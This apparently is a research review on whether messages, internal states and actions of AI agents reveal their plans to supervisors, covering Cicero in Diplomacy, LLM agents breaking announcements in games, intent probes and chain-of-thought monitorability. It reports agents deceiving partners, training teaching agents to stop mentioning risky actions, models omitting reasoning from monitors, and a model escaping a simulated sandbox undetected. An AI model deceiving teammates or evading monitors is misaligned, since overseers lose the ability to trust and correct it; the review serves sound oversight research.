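Cheng and colleagues saw receivers follow the facts in a mismatched message. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of steering deliberately. Diffusion language models start with an answer of blanks and revise it over many steps, instead of writing from left to right. The researchers let two such models exchange messages of four vectors, each 128 numbers long, while still revising their answers. They trained small networks to write and read the messages but left the models unchanged.

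In the simplest task, each agent had some of the links in a chain of facts. When the researchers changed one of the sender's facts but kept the receiver's input the same, the receiver gave the answer implied by the new fact 72.9% of the time. A predicted change in the answer is stronger evidence about the message's content than a drop in accuracy, which could have many causes.

Another task needed messages in both directions. The first agent knew which of ten slots to look up, and the second had the codes but didn't know the slot. On QASC, a set of science questions, each agent had one of the two facts needed for an answer. The table shows the receiver's accuracy.

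| Messages | Chain of facts | Slot and table | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 9.8% | 72.6% |
| Repeated exchange | 72.9% | 100.0% | 80.8% |
| Mismatched | 9.3% | 0.0% | 46.8% |
| One exchange, just before the answer | not tested | 10.8% | 87.8% |

In the slot task, a single late exchange was almost useless, because the second agent needs the slot before it can look up the code. On QASC, one late exchange beat four earlier ones by 7 points. Gazzaev and colleagues suggest that the early messages disturbed each agent while it was still working out what its own fact implied. This suggests that when a tester reads a message may matter as much as how they read it, because an early message may reflect a provisional state that the sender is about to revise.

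On QASC, the receiver scored 34 points higher with the right message than with a mismatched one, but only 8 points higher than with no message. The researchers trained the sender's network to preserve the correct answer label, so the message may largely indicate which of the eight options to choose. They also took the mismatched messages from questions with a different correct label. A receiver that followed one would therefore answer incorrectly, which helps explain why mismatched messages led to much lower scores than no message.

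### The sender's next action

All these audits check whether facts or answers reach the receiver. None tests whether a message reveals what its sender will do next, and in most of the systems the sender does nothing further. In LatentMAS, for example, the planner passes on its cache and stops. Interlat comes closest to such a test, because its messages accompany a plan and actions follow. But the actor, not the sender, carries out those actions, and Du and colleagues measured whether it completed the task, not whether it followed the plan.

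The missing measurement is of signalling, and swapping messages at the receiver can't provide it. Zhang and Emu's signalling measure wouldn't provide it either, because it concerns whether the sender's own answer is correct, and they report no values for it.

A suitable audit would need a sender that keeps working after it sends its message. Suppose two copies of an open model share a programming job. Before each step, the sender passes its cache to its teammate and then makes a tool call: it searches, opens a file, edits one, runs the tests or stops. A tester could proceed as follows:

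1. Give the sender a private instruction in some episodes, such as "run the tests before you edit anything". This plays the same role as the random-letter facts. If a probe can't predict the call even here, where the sender has read something decisive that the supervisor hasn't, the probe is probably too weak to support any negative conclusion.

2. Hold back the teammate's reply until the sender has made its call, so that the reply can't change the call.

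3. Save the sender's state just after the message and draw the next call 20 times. If the draws differ, part of the choice is still random at that point, and no message could reveal it. This sets a ceiling on what any probe can achieve.

4. Train and score probes as for any message log: one on what a supervisor already sees, such as the task and the earlier tool calls, a second with the message added, and a third with a message from another episode in which the previous call was the same.

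5. Train the second probe again on only the part of the cache that covers the sender's input, and then on only the latent thoughts.

6. Before looking at the results, choose how many bits of extra information would be too few to matter, and test for equivalence against that figure.

The size of the messages is a practical obstacle. According to Rossi and colleagues, the cache of Qwen3-8B takes up 144 KiB per token, so a message covering 1,000 tokens is about 140 MiB. A probe could easily memorise messages that large, so the tester would first have to reduce each one, for example by averaging the values in a few layers.

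Suppose the loss is 1.4 bits with the supervisor's information alone and 0.9 bits with the message added, and the repeated draws show that 0.6 bits of the choice are random. The message then supplies about 0.5 of the 0.8 predictable bits. If the copied input gives the same improvement without the latent thoughts, the supervisor could get it more easily by reading the sender's instructions. If the improvement needs the latent thoughts, the message contains something the sender computed itself. The tester could then change the private instruction and check whether the predicted and actual calls change together.

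## Comparing what language-model agents announce with what they do

When agents write to each other in ordinary language, a tester can read the sender's stated plans without a probe or a translator. If an agent writes that it will take the upper goal, the tester can check whether it does. Researchers have made this comparison mostly in games, where agents have few possible actions and the log records every one they take.

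### Cicero's plans and messages

Cicero, an AI system from Meta, plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs and then submit their moves simultaneously. They don't have to keep their promises. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reported that Cicero scored more than twice the human players' average over 40 online games.

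A planning module predicts what every player will do and chooses Cicero's moves. A language model then writes messages to fit an "intent", the moves planned for Cicero and for the player it is writing to. Filters remove messages that are nonsensical, strategically poor or inconsistent with the intent.

To train the language model, the developers needed human messages labelled with the intent behind them. The moves people finally made were a poor guide to that intent, because people lie or change their minds after writing. The developers therefore trained another model on cases where players seemed to have told the truth, and used it to predict, for each message, the moves the player would have made if the conversation had ended there.

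During play, Cicero bases its messages on the moves it currently intends to make that turn. Bakhtin and colleagues say that this maximises honesty, although it can also give away an attack. But Cicero recomputes its plan whenever it sends or receives a message and plays the latest version, so a message that was accurate when sent may be wrong by the end of the turn. Promises about later turns have less basis in Cicero's planning, because the intended moves for those turns come from a model that imitates human players, not from the planner.

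Experts judged Diplomacy messages that a language model wrote for 126 situations, before any filtering, and found 92.9% of them consistent with the plan for the next moves. A version of the model that was not given the plan still scored 83.3%, and one that was given neither the plan nor the board scored 76.2%, because many Diplomacy messages would be consistent with almost any plan.

### Turning messages into commitments

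A stricter test looks only at statements that name a move. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, trained a parser to find such statements in Diplomacy messages and write them in the notation of the game. If Germany agrees to move a fleet to Sweden and its final orders don't include that move, Germany has broken a commitment. (They take the idea of a broken commitment from *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022), in which Diplomacy agents negotiate joint plans as contracts.)

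Much of what players write can't be checked this way. Annotators labelled 8,878 pieces of text to train the parser, and about half contained no move. Only 598 described a move completely. Most of the other descriptions left out details such as which unit would move, because the other player could see this from the board.

The researchers then ran 24 games, each with two to four human players and Cicero in the remaining seats. The table shows how often the parser found a broken commitment.

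| Sender | Receiver | Messages | Broken commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero | Human | 6,960 | 0.76% |
| Cicero | Cicero | 13,319 | 0.57% |
| Human | Cicero | 5,151 | 1.2% |
| Human | Human | 2,276 | 1.5% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that humans were more deceptive than Cicero. The difference may be real, but both rates are percentages of all messages, including those that promise nothing, so a sender that talks less about its moves will look more reliable. Only 51% of the cases the parser flagged were real broken commitments, and it found 71% of all the real ones. If it misread human messages more often than Cicero's, that could explain part of the gap.

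Human players nevertheless suspected Cicero of lying more often than they suspected each other (14.4% of messages against 7.1%). These suspicions are very weak evidence of lying. Of the messages humans sent each other, senders marked 45 as lies and receivers marked 162 as suspected lies, but only five messages were marked by both.

### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

In *AI deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) reject the description of Cicero as honest. In one example, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception because Cicero made the deal with Germany before it reassured England.

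This example is compatible with a low rate of broken commitments, because an agent can be accurate about individual moves and still give a false impression of whose side it is on. A promise to defend England "if anyone invades" doesn't specify an order, so the parser would probably miss it. Wongkamjan and colleagues acknowledge that their method also misses false agreements to form an alliance. The promise to England may also have been consistent with the intent for that conversation, which covers only the moves of Cicero and the player it is writing to.

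Cicero's logs record its intent during the negotiation, so a finer test could compare each message with both the plan at the time of sending and the final orders. A message that didn't match the plan would have been false when sent, while one that matched the plan but not the orders would mean that Cicero changed its plan later. Wongkamjan and colleagues count both as broken commitments, because the receiver acts on a false belief either way, but a supervisor would want to deal with them differently.

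### Announcements the model never made

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (April 2026), Shi and colleagues tested nine language models on six one-shot games and found that the models departed from their public announcements in 56.6% of scenarios.

However, the models hadn't written those announcements. The researchers told each model in the prompt what it had "publicly announced" and what the other players had announced, then asked for its actual action and brief reasoning. They used every possible combination of announcements, so every model faced the same situations.

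If a model ignores the sentence about its own announcement and picks whatever action it prefers, its action will differ from the assigned announcement about half the time in a game with two options and about five times in six in a game with six. There were three games of each kind, so such a model would depart from its announcements about 66.7% of the time overall, with no intention to deceive anyone. GPT-5-mini's rate was 66.7%. GPT-5's rates were 50% in a two-option game about splitting a restaurant bill and 83% in a six-option game about contributing to a shared fund. The overall rate of 56.6% is about ten points below this baseline, so the assigned announcements seem to have had some influence on some models, most of all on Qwen3-30B, which departed from only 29.4% of them.

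Some departures were also what a good teammate would do. In one of the published scenarios, three fishermen share a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total. The model's assigned announcement is two fish, and the others have each announced four. If everyone keeps to this, the total is ten and nobody gets anything. By catching one fish instead, the model saves the lake for everyone, but the study still counts this as a lie. (It does classify lies by who benefits. When a departure that helped the model without harming the group was available, the models took one 72.9% of the time. The figure for departures that helped the model at the group's expense was 38.4%.)

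An agent that writes its own announcement can choose one it means to keep or one meant to mislead, so tests that assign announcements could overestimate or underestimate how often agents abandon their own. That a model abandons an assigned commitment therefore doesn't show that it would probably abandon its own, contrary to what Shi and colleagues argue.

The researchers also had GPT-5.1 read the explanations for 20,428 departures. In 49.6% of cases, the explanation didn't mention the announcement, and in another 4.3% it mentioned the announcement without acknowledging the change. Shi and colleagues interpret this as the models pursuing payoff without reflection, not deliberately deceiving. But excluding two small models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, lowers the combined figure from 54% to 42%. A model asked for brief reasoning also has little reason to discuss a statement it never made.

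### Plan, announce, act

In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026), agents did write their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan. The agents then made public announcements one after another, each seeing the earlier ones, and finally chose their actions in private. After the round, they saw what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted each other.

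The table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five were copies of the same model.

| Game | Source of conflict | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | Everyone splits the bill, whatever they order | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| El Farol bar | The bar is fun only if fewer than half go | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Shared lake | The lake collapses if the group catches too much | 74% | 54% | 10% |
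| Volunteer's dilemma | Someone must bear a cost or everyone loses more | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| Public goods | Everyone shares what each person contributes | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Weakest link | The lowest effort determines everyone's reward | 15% | 0% | 25% |

No model was reliable or unreliable in general. Claude ranged from 0% to 61.9% and Llama from 10.2% to 98.6%. Nor do the results for assigned announcements predict these. GPT-5 had departed from 83% of its assigned announcements in the weakest-link game, and GPT-5.2 broke only 15.3% of its own. In the diner's dilemma the change went the other way, from 50% to 96.7%. (The models are different versions, and the later games lasted ten rounds, so the source of the announcement isn't the only thing that changed.)

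Shi and colleagues call a broken announcement premeditated if the agent had privately planned a different action before making the announcement and then followed that plan. Averaged over the 18 combinations of model and game, about 79% of broken announcements were premeditated. Unplanned breaks were more common than premeditated ones in four of the 17 combinations that had any breaks.

The model generates the private plan on request, and Shi and colleagues caution that the plan may not reflect the computation behind the choice. The procedure also strengthens the link between plan and action, because the prompt for the final choice includes the agent's plan. An agent that reads "I'll announce cheap but order expensive" may order the expensive dish partly because it has read the plan. The plan would then be a cause of the action, which is roughly what an intention is supposed to be, but it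 wouldn't be independent evidence of an intention. A tester could check whether the plan affects the choice by withholding or replacing it before the agent chooses.

An agent's private plan doesn't always predict its action better than its public announcement does. In the volunteer's dilemma, GPT-5.2's action matched its private plan about 54% of the time and its public announcement about 71% of the time, so a supervisor who could read both would have predicted its actions better from the announcements. The agent made its announcement after seeing what some of the others had announced, so the announcement may have reflected a revised plan.

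### True statements and informative ones

How often an agent keeps its announcements does not determine how much an observer can learn from them about what it will do. In the earlier example of a sender that goes left or right equally often, announcements that were true 80% of the time gave 0.28 bits of information about the move, while announcements that were always false gave a full bit. If the sender always announced "left", half of its announcements would be true, but they would give no information about the move.

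In the diner's dilemma, Llama usually announced the expensive dish but almost always ordered the cheap one. This makes it look like the sender whose announcements are always false. An observer who expected the opposite of each announcement would usually be right, but only because Llama almost always ordered the same dish.

The payoffs show how rarely it did anything else. An expensive dish is worth $10 to the diner and costs $8, while a cheap one is worth $5 and costs $2. If a fraction e of all orders are expensive, the average payoff is

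(5 + 5e) − (2 + 6e) = 3 − e.

Llama averaged 2.99, so only about 1% of its orders were expensive. An action that predictable has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, which is the most any message could reveal about it. An observer who ignored the announcements and always predicted "cheap" would be right about 99% of the time.

The same holds for the other two models. GPT-5.2's payoff was exactly 2.00 in every case, so every agent ordered the expensive dish every time, and the announcements carried no information about what an agent would order. Claude's payoff also averaged 2.00, so it ordered the expensive dish almost every time. Claude broke 27% of its announcements and the other models broke nearly all of theirs, but no model's announcements would have been useful to someone who already knew how that model behaved.

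Claude's announcements also changed while its actions stayed the same. It kept ordering the expensive dish but started announcing that it would. It broke all of its announcements in the first round and only 6% in the second, while the average payoff barely moved from 2.00.

Claude's announcements in the weakest-link game were the most honest in the study. It kept all 1,000 of them and earned 5.00 every time, which is possible only if all five agents chose the highest effort in every round. A stranger would have been right to believe these announcements, but they were also uninformative to anyone who already knew Claude's record.

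A tester should therefore report both the share of announcements that were true and the mutual information between announcements and actions. The first matters to a new reader who takes announcements at face value, and the second to a reader who has learned the sender's habits. Shi and colleagues published only how often announcements and actions matched, which isn't enough unless the action hardly varies. For example, GPT-5.2 broke 49% of its announcements about going to the bar, but that figure alone doesn't show whether the announcements contained any information about what it would do.

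### When the partners change

A reader who relies on a sender's habits also needs those habits to last. Shi and colleagues put one Llama agent in a group with four GPT-5.2 agents. When the Llama agent announced first, it broke 47% of its announcements, compared with 98% among copies of itself. Its average payoff was 0.82, while the GPT-5.2 agents averaged 2.37. If the GPT-5.2 agents always ordered the expensive dish, both payoffs imply that Llama ordered it about 69% of the time, up from about 1%. Expecting the opposite of what Llama announced would have been wrong about half the time in this group.

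Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama lost money because it treated the others' announcements as commitments, while GPT-5.2 treated them as cheap talk. Their evidence is how often each agent's action matched what others had announced. But agents could also see what everyone had done in earlier rounds, and two agents can match because each has a favourite dish. Changing the others' announcements but not the history would show whether Llama was responding to them.

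### How much games say about teams

In most of these games an agent can gain from a false announcement, and the prompts told every agent to maximise its own payoff. Agents that share a reward have no such motive, as long as the receiver responds sensibly to the truth, so the high rates in the diner's dilemma are poor estimates of how often teammates would mislead each other.

The weakest-link game comes closest to a shared task, because everyone benefits if all five agents work hard. Averaged over the three models, agents broke 13% of their announcements there, compared with 44% to 74% in the other games. This fits the theory, though the evidence comes from only one game. But honesty didn't guarantee good teamwork, since GPT-5.2 kept about 85% of its announcements and earned an average of 0.62 out of a possible 5.

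Agents can also be unreliable when no one gains from it. The September 2026 study by Lorè and colleagues, on messages that don't themselves affect payoffs, included a game called Harmony. In this game, each player does better by choosing A whatever the other does, and both do best if they both choose A. Without messages, pairs of Qwen 2.5 7B agents switched between A and B at 99.8% of opportunities. When each agent could send a one-sentence message before every round, the rate fell to 9.3%.

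Lorè and colleagues measured whether agents repeated their last action, not whether they did what their messages said, so less switching doesn't show that the messages committed the agents to a plan. An agent that switches less also isn't necessarily more predictable. One that alternates between A and B switches every time, yet anyone who has noticed the pattern can predict its next move.

The content of the messages explains only part of the effect. The researchers replayed recorded games and changed only the latest message in the prompt. In Qwen, the partner's real message lowered expected switching by 12.9 percentage points, and unrelated text lowered it by 7.4. When they presented the unrelated text as the partner's, expected switching rose by 8.2 points, so Qwen responded to what its partner seemed to be saying. In Falcon 3 7B, unrelated text lowered expected switching about as much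 as the real message.

Presenting the game as a team activity didn't reliably help. Messages made behaviour steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and description, and less steady in five. In all five, the description presented the situation as a social or team one.

### Announcements in team tasks

There is less direct evidence from real team tasks. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) examined records of language-model agents working together on tasks such as programming, and sorted their failures into 14 types. One is a mismatch between reasoning and action, in which an agent decides on one action and takes another. Others include withholding information from teammates and ignoring what they said.

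The taxonomy shows that such mismatches happen among agents that are supposed to be cooperating, even with no reward for deception. It doesn't show how reliable announcements are, because it counts failures and leaves out the times agents did what they said they would. A mismatch between reasoning and action also need not involve a false message, since an agent's reasoning may never reach its teammates.

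Apparent mismatches can also come from how researchers process their data. In their April study, Shi and colleagues assigned Qwen3-30B an announcement of zero fish. In its published explanation, the model argues for keeping to the announcement and concludes that zero is the best choice, but its recorded catch is five. The model may have contradicted itself. But the researchers asked each question five times and recorded the most common answer, so the published explanation may belong to a different answer.

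A tester could measure reliability in a team task by adapting the method that Wongkamjan and colleagues used for Diplomacy. In a programming team, the log of tool calls plays the part of the final orders:

1. Collect every message that commits its sender to a checkable step, such as "I'll run the tests before I edit the parser". Keep requests, opinions and reports of finished work separate.
2. Decide in advance how long the agent has to carry out the step. "Next" might mean the next tool call, and "before I submit" any call up to that point.
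3. Record whether the agent kept to the announcement, told its teammates about a change, or changed course without telling them. Put cases where the step became impossible or pointless in a separate group.
4. Have people check a sample of the labels for each type of agent, so that differences in writing style don't pass for differences in honesty.
5. Compare the announcements with what a supervisor would have predicted from the agents' roles and the state of the task. If the testing agent always runs the tests after an edit, its announcement adds nothing, however faithfully it keeps to it.

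The tester should also work backward from the actions that matter most, looking for messages that announced them. Suppose agents overwrite files 50 times in a project and announce ten of the overwrites beforehand. Even if the agents did everything they announced, a supervisor who relied on the messages would have had no warning of the other 40.

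## Messages compared with internal states and observed actions

Even if an agent never announces a plan in a message, its network may encode the plan before the agent acts on it, and its earlier actions may point to the plan. How useful messages are as evidence depends on what they add to these two sources.

### Finding a plan inside an agent

An intent vector is a list of numbers inside an agent that is supposed to encode what the agent intends to do. To test one, a researcher decodes a plan from it, compares the plan with what the agent later does, and then edits the vector to see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

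Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight board. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent learned by trial and error and has no built-in planner. Each of its three layers holds 32 numbers for every square of the board.

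The researchers trained linear probes on the agent's internal state to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. "Never" was a possible answer to both. The correct answers came from the agent's actions in the rest of the episode, so the probes' scores also measured how well the decoded plans matched later behaviour. These probes did far better than probes given the board instead, but that baseline was weak because, in the main comparison, the board probes were also linear and were given at most a three-by-three patch. The result shows that the agent had worked out a route, but a stronger probe given the whole board might have predicted the same one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate, as expected if the agent was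 still planning.

For the editing test, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and its vector for the correct direction at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added vectors of similar size from untrained probes.

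| Layer edited | Agent's route, real vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, real vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors, tested as a control, often worked too, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can push the agent onto the long one. Without this control, the edits would have looked more precise than they were. The results show that the agent acts on these numbers, but not that it makes a decision once and keeps to it, because the researchers repeated the "never" edit at every step.

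### Editing a robot's intent

*Act with Intent* (Lee, Mo and Han, 2026) built an intent vector into a robot's policy, where "intent" means the immediate objective, such as grasping a spoon. During training, a separate vision-language model processed demonstration clips about 1.6 seconds long and interpreted what each one accomplished. The robot's action network learned to recover that interpretation from the robot's camera image, instruction and body state.

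The table shows average success on four simulated tabletop tasks.

| Condition | Success |
|---|---|
| Policy trained without an intent vector | 61.5% |
| Intent vector left alone | 85.5% |
| Intent vector set to zero | 45.5% |
| Intent edited to match the same task | 84.5% |
| Intent edited to match another task | 45.2% |
| Random noise | 1.0% |

With the vector set to zero, the robot did worse than a policy that never had one. The researchers had trained the policy to depend on the vector, so it was bound to do worse without it, even if the tasks don't require an intent vector. In about half of the training updates, the action network could get information about the scene and the instruction only through the vector. Another training objective penalised the network for doing as well with a different example's vector as with the correct one.

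The edits, which changed both the intent vector and the representations computed from it, are better evidence about content. An edit towards the same task barely reduced success, so the drop to 45.2% must come from what the other edits contained. But lower success on the original task doesn't show that the robot was pursuing the other task.

Lee and colleagues also changed the stage of the task that the vector encoded. When they forced a late stage, the robot moved to the towel where the spoon belonged and pressed down with an empty gripper, as if it were already holding the spoon. The edit predicts this specific error. However, the editing itself also reduced success. When they forced the stage the robot was actually in, success fell to between 32% and 70% on the three tasks with published figures.

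This vector adds no information for an observer who has the robot's inputs, because the policy computes it deterministically from them, and anyone who has read the instruction already knows the task. The vector could help an observer who has only a log of movements, because vectors were more alike when the robot pursued the same objective with different movements than when it pursued different objectives with similar movements (average similarity of 0.150 versus −0.017).

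### Intentions that a model encodes but doesn't act on

In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) gave six language models messages from a person sharing something they had made, such as a birdhouse. An opening sentence made clear whether the person wanted recognition or criticism, and the rest of the message was the same either way. In all six models, a linear probe identified the sender's intent perfectly, even with wordings it hadn't been trained on. A classifier that only counted words did no better than chance.

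Three of the models often failed to act on that intent. They offered unrequested feedback to 35–43% of the people who wanted only recognition, compared with 7–18% for the other three. In one model, Qwen2.5-3B, the probe was perfect at layer 24, but pushing the internal state towards "recognition" there barely changed the replies: the share that respected the sender's wish went from 65% to 67%. The same kind of edit at layer 28 raised it to 100%. (Kwon cautions that features a model does act on might show the same delay.)

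The probe found the *sender's* intent encoded inside the receiver, so an intent vector read from one agent may not represent that agent's own intent. An agent that has just read its teammate's message will probably encode the teammate's plan as well as its own, along with options it has considered and rejected. On the two-goal grid, a tester could easily mistake one agent's plan for the other's. Whenever the team succeeds, the two agents go to different goals, so in those episodes a probe could score perfectly by decoding the teammate's plan and outputting the opposite goal. To tell the two plans apart, the tester would need to include episodes in which both agents set off for the same goal.

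A successful edit also doesn't settle whether a model had understood the request. In two of Kwon's models, the edit that stopped unwanted feedback also suppressed feedback that people had asked for, from 77% of replies to 7% in one and from 80% to 12% in the other. The edit may have suppressed feedback regardless of the request, instead of helping the model act on what it had understood.

### Three sources on the same footing

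| Source | What an observer needs | What it misses | How to measure what it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | The channel's log, and a way to read the code | Plans the sender leaves out, misstates or later changes | Predict from states and actions, then add messages |
| Internal states | The network's numbers as it runs | Choices not yet made, and effects the agent doesn't track | Predict from messages and actions, then add states |
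| Past actions | A log of actions and the situations in which the agent took them | Choices not yet acted on, and which of several goals a move serves | Predict from messages and states, then add actions |

A fair comparison requires the same target, test episodes and cut-off time for every predictor. The fall in log loss measures what each source adds, as it does for messages and observations.

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested how much an agent's internal states help predict its actions, beyond what an observer can see. They predicted the next five moves of four Sokoban agents and counted a prediction as correct only if all five moves matched. One of the agents, MuZero, searches through simulated moves before it acts. A predictor given the board and the current move was right 40% of the time, and adding the sequence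 of moves MuZero had explored most raised this to 87%. For the two agents without an explicit plan, hidden activations improved predictions only moderately.

The researchers also painted a random empty square blue and predicted whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. For the same two agents, hidden activations didn't improve these predictions at all. Chung and colleagues think the agents may have ignored the colour because it had no effect on their reward. A supervisor may care about many such events, such as whether a robot will cross a wet floor, and the robot's internal state may contain nothing about them.

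Someone with a copy of the policy can also run it in a simulation and watch what it does. With an accurate simulation, this predicted MuZero's behavior better than reading its plans did. With less accurate simulations, this method's predictions of the agents' moves generally worsened more than predictions based on explicit plans did.

In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a language-model agent would eventually fail at a crafting or shopping task. Probes on hidden states were generally informative from the first round. Predictions from behaviour were barely better than chance then, and became useful only around the third or fourth round, when more than a third of the episodes had already ended. Adding behaviour to the probes did not improve the predictions. But "behaviour" meant five simple numbers, including the length of the output and a count of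 rounds with error messages. The five numbers left out what the agent had written and what its task was, both of which affect the hidden state. A monitor that read the transcript might close much of the gap.

None of these experiments included messages between agents, so they can't show what messages would add. A message can add information beyond the sender's internal state because language models usually pick their words partly at random. Without that randomness, the state would fully determine the message, which would then add nothing. Suppose an agent is equally inclined towards both goals, happens to write "I'll take the upper goal", and then sticks to it because the sentence is now part of its context. Just before the message, a tester could not have predicted the choice from the agent's past actions or internal state. The choice was uncertain by one full bit, which the message removed.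 Afterwards, the internal state reflects the message too, so a tester who reads the state only then would conclude that the message added nothing. Testers should therefore record the state both before and after each message.

Latent messages are even harder to distinguish from internal states, because anyone who logs the channel records part of the sender's internal state without having to instrument the model.

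### Why partial evidence can be worth having

A thousand tokens of message text take up a few kilobytes, far less than the key-value cache for the same text. But storage isn't always a problem for internal states, since a probe like the one Ruan and colleagues used needs only one vector per round. Access is often the bigger obstacle, because companies that sell closed models generally don't give customers the models' internal states.

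Some messages also arrive before the action, when a supervisor can still intervene. They can reveal a choice that the situation leaves open, as in the example above. Even incomplete messages can be useful, because a channel too small for a whole plan can still carry a warning about one dangerous step.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) take a similar position on the reasoning a model writes before answering. They accept that reading it will miss some misbehaviour, as every known oversight method does, but recommend it alongside other methods. They also warn that the ability to monitor this reasoning may be fragile, and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

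### When harmless messages reassure too much

The most serious objection is that a supervisor may keep trusting messages after they become unreliable. Suppose 1% of a team's jobs involve sabotage, and a monitor that reads the messages catches 80% of those, with no false alarms. A job that passes the monitor then has about a 0.2% chance of involving sabotage. If the messages become blander and the monitor catches only 10%, that chance rises to about 0.9%, close to the 1% chance without a monitor. A supervisor who still believed the old figure and stopped checking the files would be worse off than one who had never read the messages. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reported that monitoring reasoning text can similarly fail if the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

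The best reply is to let messages trigger extra checks but never cancel existing ones. Bland messages would then give the supervisor fewer warnings, but the other checks would work as well as before. Messages are attractive because they could reduce the supervisor's work, but much of that benefit is lost if the supervisor still has to run every other check.

Agents can also coordinate without relying on messages, through habit or through changes to their shared surroundings. For example, one agent may rename a file, and another may take this as a signal that it is free to edit. Copies of the same model may predict each other's choices. If the team coordinates just as well in a mismatched-message test, something other than the content of the messages is producing the coordination. The messages might still predict what their senders will do, as they did for the agents of Lowe and colleagues,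 but a supervisor would have to look in the action log for the signals the team depends on.

Training can change an agent's messages more than its actions. Suppose developers penalise an agent whenever its messages mention overwriting a teammate's file. The agent can avoid the penalty by not overwriting files or by not mentioning it, and the second may well be easier to learn. In both cases, the message log will contain fewer mentions of overwriting. If a project had 50 overwrites before training, ten of them announced, and 45 afterwards, one of them announced, then overwrites fell by 10% and announcements by 90%.

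Developers can keep the message monitor's verdicts out of the reward and compare announced overwrites with actual ones after every update, but neither measure fully solves the problem. If they discard versions of a model whose messages look alarming, they still select for harmless-looking messages, even if training never penalizes alarming ones. A shared reward instead encourages agents to disclose their plans, because hiding a plan from a teammate that needs it hurts the team, but only if the teammate has no other way to find out.

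### Whether readable signals are getting worse

Most of the 2026 evidence concerns the reasoning that models write for themselves. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report on tests that the UK's AI Security Institute ran on frontier models before release. They found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

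凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best among the tested models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

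OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined the same two abilities, working without written reasoning and controlling what is written, as imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor. Models that were better at basic text prediction could do more without written reasoning, and reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over what they wrote. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale.

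The meanings of words may also drift. *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026) summarises a podcast interview with Bronson Schoen, who reads models' reasoning as a researcher at the safety organisation Apollo Research. Schoen said words such as "vantage" and "illusions" became much more common during training and estimated that they kept roughly their English meaning only about a third of the time.

Messages between agents may stay informative for longer than private reasoning as models improve. A model writes out its reasoning partly because it can't do all the work internally, and it needs to do this less as it gets better. But a teammate that hasn't seen a file still has to learn what is in it. Messages that report facts should therefore stay useful for longer than messages that announce plans, which a capable teammate can often guess. This argument rests on what messages are for, and the 2026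 studies didn't test it. Even if it is right, people may not be able to read the messages, because teammates that train together can adapt to each other's changing vocabulary.

A supervisor who stops reading messages because they have become less reliable cannot simply rely on the record of actions instead, because it has a similar problem. The institute also had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the least protected version, a pre-release copy of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for models tested earlier. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated steps, so the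 action log was still useful.
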